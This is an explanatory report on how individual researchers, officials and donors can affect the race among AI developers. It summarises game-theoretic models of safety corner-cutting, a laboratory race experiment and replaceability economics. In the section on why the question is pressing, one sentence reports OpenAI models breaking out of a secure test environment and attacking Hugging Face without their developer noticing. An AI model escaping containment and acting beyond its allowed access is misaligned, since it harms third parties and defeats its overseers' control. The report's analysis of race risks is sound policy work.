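# Individual career choices and the race to build advanced AI

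## What is the AI race, and where can one person affect it?

The AI race is the competition to build ever more capable artificial intelligence. A handful of companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for the economic and military advantages they expect from the technology. Many people in and around the industry think the competition is dangerous, because a competitor that fears falling behind has a reason to move faster or spend less on safety. This pressure is usually called *race dynamics*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, classes it as a "risk amplifier" because it pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately, which makes accidents, misuse and loss of control all more likely.

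Whether one researcher, official or donor can change the AI race depends first on what the competitors need and how much of it individuals supply.

### The competitors

A *frontier developer*, or frontier lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. At the start of December 2026, the three that stand out are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX (which owns the Grok models) also train their own large models, but they matter little in the market, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies' models. Chinese developers include Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

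The ranking of the top AI models changes often. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model quality in November. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts twelve models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year. Observers disagree about which companies lead. Pejic sees a two-horse race between Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had used the same phrase for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models he scored level.

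The *lead* is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The US and China both compete and cooperate on AI. In September, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and named China as the only other contender, The National reported. His government restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors. The two governments have also opened a dialogue on advanced AI and agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation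 and competition* (2026). Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. As Bessent described them, none of these steps limits how fast either country may develop AI.

The two contests reinforce each other. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one of his reasons for refusing to stop is the danger that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

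### What they need, and who supplies it

Money comes first because it buys most of the other things the companies need. In the third quarter of 2026, by Pejic's figures, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, and both were growing by about half every quarter. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead because, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains, Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI subtracts the partners' share. Parekh puts the companies' commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is about seventeen times the $53 billion of revenue that Goldman Sachs expects it to earn this year. The commitments presumably stretch over many years, but a company with such obligations needs investors to keep believing in its growth.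 In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised $81 billion.

No ordinary individual supplies a noticeable part of that. The same is true of chips and training data. A few manufacturers and the officials who grant export licences decide what chips each competitor gets, and millions of people produce the training data, so no one person's contribution matters.

Researchers are different. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, reports that Anthropic has some 5,300 employees and that their average stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price. Early employees hold far more than recent ones. Companies also compete for particular people. John Jumper, the Nobel laureate who led the protein-folding project AlphaFold at Google, left for Anthropic in June. Lilian Weng announced on 27 July that she was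 leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, citing exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be taking charge of OpenAI's research on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese trade report, covers both moves, and its headline calls keeping staff, rather than computing power, the AI giants' biggest crisis.

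The competitors also need political permission. The White House has planned to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and objections to data centres and electricity bills made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. Officials, voters and local residents all have some influence, though most have only a little. Labour is the one input that competitors acquire one person at a time, which is why much of the debate about individuals concerns which jobs they take.

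### Four terms

*Capabilities work* is work whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful, such as finding a way to train a model on twice as many chips at once. *Safety work* is work whose main aim is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, such as building a test that catches a model deceiving its users. A project can be both, since work aimed at safety can also make models more powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the method made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field.

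*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they hadn't. If a grant lets a watchdog group open one year earlier than it otherwise would have, the donor's impact is that extra year of work, not everything the group does.

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. A developer with a hundred nearly equal applicants for a post loses little when one of them declines it. If, hypothetically, that person would have produced ten units of useful work a year and the next candidate would produce eight, the developer loses two units a year, not ten. This calculation leaves out the other job that the next candidate would have done. 80,000 Hours also doubts that replacements are so easy to find. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce, in which case an extra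 recruit adds to the total amount of work rather than just displacing someone.

### Four routes for one person

The most obvious way for one person to affect the race is to work for an AI company or decline to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and urged others in the field to use the moment "to call for different conditions". He was one of about 5,300 employees. That fraction understates the effect of losing someone like Jumper, and probably overstates the effect of losing a typical recruit whom the company can soon replace.

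Rival companies can also learn from a person's choice of employer. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to join. He claims that "almost without fail" the rivals become more interested in that practice after a few such messages. The evidence for this is his own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever it is known for, and rivals may then overrate how much that matters to recruits.

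Someone who already works for an AI developer can try to change it from inside by writing its safety rules, running its tests, arguing with managers or refusing to sign off a release. This work can also affect other companies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for developing and releasing more powerful systems safely, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced within about a year. How much an employee can change depends heavily on their position. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's management recently moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than a hundred further employees. A junior employee has far less influence, and 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly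 in the hope of shifting a company's culture.

Officials, legislative staff, independent evaluators and campaigners work on the rules from outside the AI companies. A law can bind every developer in a country at once, which no resignation can do. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which does not bind its rivals. A law that binds them all would be hard to get, as Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

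The remaining route is to donate money. A donor cannot outbid companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars, but can pay for research, scrutiny and advocacy that no company has a commercial reason to fund. Some of the largest potential donors got their wealth from the race. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have each pledged 80 per cent of their founding shares to charity, more than $17 billion each at the share price in the week Anthropic listed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026).

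### Slower, safer, or with someone else in front

People who say they want to "help with the race" may want every competitor to slow down, a more careful competitor to lead, or fewer accidents at whatever speed the competitors choose. A single act can advance one of these aims and set back another.

An engineer who does capabilities work at the developer she considers most careful improves its chance of leading, but she also speeds up at least one competitor, and perhaps all of them. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Zvi argues that a company that races to the front to set a good example gives its rivals a reason to race as well. Her choice makes sense only if the gain from a better leader outweighs the time lost to a faster race. That depends on how much better the leader is and whether its lead lasts long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on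 Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety when it would need it.

A delay by one company slows the whole field only if its rivals wait too. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model (the first and most expensive stage of building one) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its makers intend). This may well make the model safer, but it shrinks Anthropic's lead if rivals don't wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that an earlier delay, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

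A slowdown might not make the outcome safer, even if it covered everyone. 80,000 Hours describes a *hardware overhang*, in which research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Progress may then come in a rush later, leaving less time to study each generation of models. A slowdown that applied only to American companies could also help Chinese developers catch up. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. Amodei shares some of that confidence but still counts China among his reasons against a pause.

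### Why the question is pressing now

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support a mechanism for deliberately pacing development. That summer OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI research, without OpenAI noticing. When Coxon resigned and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. On 30 November, hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Staff who favour restraint therefore have more colleagues who share their view than they did a year ago, including some in management.

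AI systems are taking over part of the research. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and Amodei thinks that AI may be able to build its own successors in the near future. If he is right, an individual engineer will have less and less effect by withholding her labour, while the people who decide what the AI systems may work on will have more influence. Anyone whose leverage comes from scarce technical skill therefore has a reason to think about using it soon.

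### Is "race" the right word?

A sceptic can object that "race" is misleading, because a race has a finishing line and one winner, whereas the best AI model changes within weeks and several companies earn billions at once. The companies also don't always move as fast as they can. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) compared that August to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers slow down behind a safety car, though the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

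The more serious charge is that talk of a race helps to create one. A government that believes the winner takes everything will not wait for its rival, and a company that expects others to keep going will do the same. Some of the history supports this. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces the "race-like dynamic" to a quarrel among particular people, the split between OpenAI and the group that left to found Anthropic. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it was unsure it wanted to "kick off a race". He evidently thought at the time that a company could choose whether to start one.

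The word "race" is apt even without a finishing line if whoever slows down alone is put at a disadvantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the boom began without Anthropic, and Amodei says Anthropic's delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic also warned investors in its share filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The disadvantage is not always visible. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning its latest delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence that investors see no downside to caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

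The claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is partly right. Competitors keep racing partly because of what they believe their rivals will do, and people can change those beliefs, for example with inspections or credible promises. But a single competitor that merely stops saying "race" does not change its rivals' incentives. Formal models of races address how large the penalty is for slowing down alone and what would reduce it.

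## Why do competing developers cut safety, and what would make them stop?

A developer that holds a model back for another month of tests bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit if the tests prevent a disaster. It may also lose customers to a less careful company, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. These incentives are enough to explain why a company full of worried people might still spend too little on safety, but not how large the shortfall is or what would change the company's behaviour. Nobody has data from a finished race to advanced AI, so economists and game theorists have built mathematical models that reduce the competitors, their payoffs and the risk of disaster to a few numbers.

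### A leader is only as safe as its lead allows

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

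A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, which measures how much worse the team finds a rival's safe win than its own. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins safely, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, because s is its own chance of success. But the runner-up can still win by taking fewer precautions. To draw level it must cut its safety to s − Δ, which is then its chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So the runner-up tries to overtake only if

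s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety, s, to min(1, Δ/e) without tempting the runner-up, so it can be completely safe if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk drops to 40 per cent. The runner-up is then indifferent between overtaking, which gives it a 0.3 chance of a payoff of 1, and conceding, which gives it a 0.6 chance of a payoff of 0.5. Every team in this model wants to avoid a disaster, and the danger comes entirely from how close the teams are and how much they mind losing.

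The number of teams matters because the top team's lead is usually smaller when more teams compete. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 0.9, the average lead is 0.3 with two teams and 0.15 with five. At an enmity of 1, the average risk of disaster is 70 per cent and 85 per cent respectively.

The teams suffer from this too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model, and its formula gives each of the two teams an expected payoff of 0.15 from the race. If both took full precautions, each could expect 0.5.

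### What one worker changes in this model

In the model, someone choosing an employer makes the race safer by helping the leader and more dangerous by helping the runner-up. An engineer who extends the lead from 0.3 to 0.31 cuts the risk from 70 to 69 per cent at an enmity of 1, or from 40 to 38 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. If she instead helps the runner-up narrow the lead to 0.29, the risk rises to 71 or 42 per cent. Helping the team in third place doesn't change the risk unless that team catches the runner-up. If she helps the runner-up enough to overtake the leader, the risk climbs to 100 per cent when the two are level, then falls as the new leader pulls away.

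This result depends on some generous assumptions. The model doesn't represent time, so it leaves out the downsides of a faster race. The leader in the model also converts its whole lead into safety because it has no other use for it, whereas a real company can use a lead to win customers. Anyone who argues for strengthening a careful leader needs to address both points.

Safety researchers can also reduce how much time developers save by cutting corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, risk falls when capability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. When corner-cutting decides nearly everything, the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes this balance, though researchers could favour approaches in which recklessness adds little speed. Shortening a safety test from a month to a day has a similar effect, since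 a rival who skips it then saves only a day.

Armstrong and colleagues think enmity is the parameter people can change most directly, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A company has high enmity in this sense if its investors lose everything when a competitor wins, even if its staff are friendly with the competitor's.

### When both sides want safety and neither chooses it

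Armstrong's teams choose once, whereas the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) race over many rounds and choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones skip the cost and move at a faster speed v. (The paper uses s for this speed, but this report already uses s for the safety level.) Every round brings some income, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained.

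The method is evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the modeller works out which habit spreads. In a short race, where the prize dwarfs the income along the way, the result comes down to a few payoffs. Take v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, and measure each payoff as a share of the prize per round of a safe race:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
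| Developer plays SAFE | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer plays UNSAFE | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If two developers both work safely, they split a prize worth 1 and get 0.5 each. If both cut corners, they finish one and a half times as fast, which would be worth 0.75 each, but they have only a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, so each can expect 0.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

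Developers do better if they all play SAFE than if they all play UNSAFE when 1/2 > (1 − p)v/2, which means p > 1 − 1/v. But SAFE spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against a rival that is equally likely to play either way. That requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(v + v/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between them, developers would all be better off playing SAFE, but imitation leads them to play UNSAFE.

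Under the same payoffs, this zone contains two different problems. When p is below about 67 per cent, a developer does better by cutting corners even if its rival is certain to play SAFE, so a promise from the rival won't help and someone has to change the payoffs. When p is between 67 and 78 per cent, a developer that trusted its rival to be safe would choose to be safe too, so reassurance would be enough.

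Han and colleagues conclude that when p is below 33 per cent, cutting corners is better for all the developers and regulation would do harm. That conclusion does not carry over to catastrophic risks, because the model counts the developers' lost winnings but not the lives of everyone else. Even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate, would fall well below the threshold. The threshold is lower when cutting corners gains less speed. If it makes a developer only 10 per cent faster, the dilemma starts at a risk of about 9 per cent.

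In a long race, where the prize is so distant that the income from each round matters more than winning it, safe behavior spreads more easily, particularly when careless developers are likely to be caught. A tit-for-tat strategy, which starts SAFE and then copies the rival's last move, does not change these thresholds in a short race.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions in which a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival by also slowing itself down. If the sanction is strong enough to halt them both, safety spreads throughout the dilemma zone. But when the risk is low, the same sanction would block progress that benefits the developers. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem. The paper's examples are actions individuals can take: reporting misconduct to the authorities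 or the press, refusing to collaborate with careless companies, and taking knowledge or staff to careful ones.

### What people did in a laboratory race

These models assume that competitors respond to payoffs in a particular way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them up, and asked each to run a company competing with their partner's. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the opening round.

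Playing Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and playing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2. If one played Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner then risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

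Both preregistered predictions failed. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent acted no more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and a person's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

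The rival's last move was a better predictor. After a rival played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main analyses. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113, not significant). When a player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed,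 so the patterns are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment.

The design has other limits. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people would have been without one. A setback hurt only the player who caused it. The participants did not have to answer to a board, and 44 per cent of them came from South Africa. Still, the experiment is some evidence that people respond more readily to what a competitor does than to a stated probability of disaster, which suggests that better risk estimates alone may not slow the race.

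### Can a rival see that you have slowed down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

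In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm that stops adds no further risk and keeps earning from what it has already built. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 2 per cent but carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Each firm would then prefer to stop, provided the other does too. If each can see at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by this point at the latest, because the first to stop knows that the other, now racing alone, will also find it best to stop.

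If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may fall far behind before the other notices, and both may race until disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, they always stop eventually, but each would rather the other stop first, so they race somewhat too far.

The outcome also depends on trust, since each firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is high, two reasonable firms almost never do. In between, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can raise the risk of disaster before lowering it, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first.

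Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a related argument without equations in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat underinvestment in safety as a collective action problem, and argue that companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another and would lose little if a rival cheated.

Real companies can pause and start again, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed at any time, while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed, slower rate. The danger begins when the frontier, meaning the most capable model, gets ahead of safety. "Pacing" means letting the frontier advance no faster than safety does. Suppose the frontier starts level with safety, safety advances at half the racing speed, and each firm's profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced. Both firms then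 do better by pacing once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5 per cent a year.

Firms may race even when both would do better by pacing themselves. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when the risk is high. In between, both are stable, so firms that expect a race get one. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, which gives safety researchers some influence over the race. But even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms can, racing would remain stable at low enough risks.

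Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If rivals learn about a model only when it is released, its developer can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example above, with enmity of 1, the risk is 70 per cent when everyone's capabilities are known but 55 per cent when the teams don't know even their own. The results differ because Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so a leader that sees a close rival drops most of its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals are doing and can show restraint in response to restraint by others. This suggests that an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor placed inside a developer with nearly the same access as staff, could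 help by confirming that a company has slowed down without revealing how good its models are.

### More rivals and a shared disaster

A catastrophe at one company would hurt all of them. Every competitor therefore has a reason to be cautious, but not a strong enough one, because each weighs only its own share of the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the racing comes from companies ignoring the losses others would bear, and how much from the contest for commercial leadership.

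Each of the three labs in his model decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. If the labs decided together, a cut of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) would make up for the profits delayed by one more month. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it would require a cut of 0.75 points. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. The competing labs therefore get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6 per cent chance under a common rule.

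The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the value of a head start so that three labs devote half their computing power to capability research. His finding that the contest causes most of the racing depends heavily on these assumptions. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which he can remove the causes, but 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead.

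In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk in a race only from 75 to about 54 per cent. If the labs also coordinate their pace, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in this model it does not slow the race.

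Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint by all. Rivals may slow down a little or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Rivals in their model should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, according to a summary by the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026). Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a company that holds back will influence its competitors or lose ground to them.

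In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they shift resources towards speed as more firms join. Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off by reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work). Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would help explain why executives warn about AI while building it, and why they ask for rules that bind everyone.

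In these models, more competitors usually mean more danger. With Gan's numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four. But a publicly funded developer that put safety first could make the race safer by joining it, according to UChicago Harris. Extra resources can also reduce risk when there are few firms, because the firms spend part of the extra on safety, so a cap on computing power might increase risk.

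A small group of people can change the number of competitors, as OpenAI employees did when they left to found Anthropic. In Armstrong's model, going from two teams to three raises the average risk from 70 to about 78 per cent under the assumptions used earlier. To defend their decision, the founders have to point to something the model leaves out, such as a new competitor's effect on how careful the others are.

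Gan's ideal version of open source would have the opposite effect from a new rival. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

### What could change, and who could change it

None of these models includes individual workers. A person can affect the modeled race only by changing one of the parameters below, and the models don't estimate how much one person can change any of them.

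| Parameter | Effect in the models | Who could change it | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | A longer lead allows the leader more precautions | Engineers choosing an employer; investors; officials who license chip exports | The leader spends its lead on safety, and speeding it up has no other cost |
| Enmity | Less enmity means less risk at any given lead | Executives who share research or merge projects; investors with stakes in several developers; diplomats | Competitors can estimate how much their rivals mind losing |
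| Perceived risk | A high enough risk makes safety or pacing the stable choice | Safety researchers; evaluators; employees who speak publicly | Competitors believe the estimates and act on them; participants in the experiment did not distinguish 60 from 90 per cent |
| Number of racers | More racers usually mean more speed and more risk | Founders; investors; competition authorities | The newcomer is like the others; a safety-first entrant can reduce risk |
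| Information | Seeing a rival slow down helps; seeing how close it is can hurt | Embedded evaluators; whistleblowers; developers that disclose internal models | Competitors can respond to what they see, and trust each other enough to stop first |
| Penalty for unsafe conduct | A strong penalty makes safety pay throughout the dilemma zone | Legislators and regulators; business partners; staff who report misconduct | Someone detects the conduct in time, and the risk is high enough to justify the lost speed |

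## How much does one researcher's work speed up AI development?

An average researcher who joins a frontier developer probably speeds it up by a few hours a year at most. This estimate combines two uncertain numbers, which are how many extra people end up working in AI when one more person is willing to, and how much progress each extra person adds. A few exceptional people may speed it up by days or weeks, and AI systems that do research could increase everyone's effect or reduce it to almost nothing.

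### Would someone else do the work anyway?

The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone else would take it and save perhaps nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is then one life a week, not ten. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie declines an engineering job at a petrochemical company, the company hires someone else and emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. By this argument, a researcher who refuses to work on frontier AI barely slows it down. (Whether that makes it right to take the job is a separate moral question.)

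The argument assumes a fixed number of jobs. MacAskill grants in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses labour economics to work out how. When one more person offers to work, pay falls very slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving for other fields. An *elasticity* measures the size of each response. The elasticity of demand, η_D, is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply, η_S, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work falls. One extra willing worker then raises employment by

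η_D / (η_D + η_S),

which is between 0 and 1.

If 100 more people want to join a field of 10,000 researchers with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 3, pay falls by 0.25 per cent. Employers create 25 jobs, and 75 other people do something else, so each newcomer adds a quarter of a job on average. If the elasticities were swapped, each would add three quarters of a job, and if they were equal, half. Kuhn uses the same ratio in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* to argue that ordinary economics does not predict full replacement.

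Economists have rarely measured these elasticities for particular occupations, and their measurements disagree. 80,000 Hours cites one study of nurses that put the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, each newcomer would add between 0.2 and 0.9 jobs, depending on the estimate.

A newcomer's effect also depends on how employers hire. A newcomer adds no jobs if a regulator or a budget caps the number of posts, but adds nearly a whole job if they meet an employer's high standard and the employer hires everyone who does and still has vacancies. 80,000 Hours gives the charity evaluator GiveWell and the trading firm Jane Street as likely examples of this "threshold hiring".

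Frontier developers don't seem to have a fixed number of posts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But a good software engineer has many other well-paid options, which makes supply elastic and suggests that each person who joins adds less than half a job on net. Given both considerations, half a job is a reasonable guess for an ordinary engineer. The figure is probably close to one for someone with a rare skill that a developer has been trying to hire for months.

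This changes MacAskill's arithmetic a lot. If Sophie's application adds half a job, she displaces only half of a worker who would have saved nine lives a week. Her net contribution rises from one life a week to 5.5, even if the person she displaces does nothing useful elsewhere.

### From one more person to hours of progress

Economists often describe output with a Cobb–Douglas production function, which *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also applies to AI research. In its simplest form,

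rate of progress ∝ labour^α × compute^(1−α),

where compute is the computing power available for research. The exponent α is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour grows by 1 per cent and compute stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 2,000 technical staff and α is 0.4. One more average researcher increases labour by 0.05 per cent and progress by 0.4 times that, or 0.02 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so she saves the developer about 1.75 hours a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

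| Illustrative assumption | Extra progress | Time saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff, α = 0.4, no replacement | 0.02% | 1.75 hours |
| She adds only half a job | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| α = 0.7 | 0.035% | 3 hours |
| α = 0.1 | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Compute is the only bottleneck | 0 | 0 |
| People are the only bottleneck | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| She is worth 100 average researchers | 2% | 1 week |

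The assumption in the last row matters most and is the hardest to check. It changes the answer by days, while the others change it by hours. A few people can be worth many average researchers because they decide how a developer uses its chips, though nobody writes code a hundred times as fast as a competent colleague. If a research manager chooses experiments so well that the same chips produce 1 per cent more useful results, progress rises by 0.6 per cent, or about 53 hours a year. That makes the manager worth 30 average researchers. Replaceability hardly reduces the figure for such people, because a developer that replaces someone worth 100 average researchers with an average one still loses the equivalent of 99.

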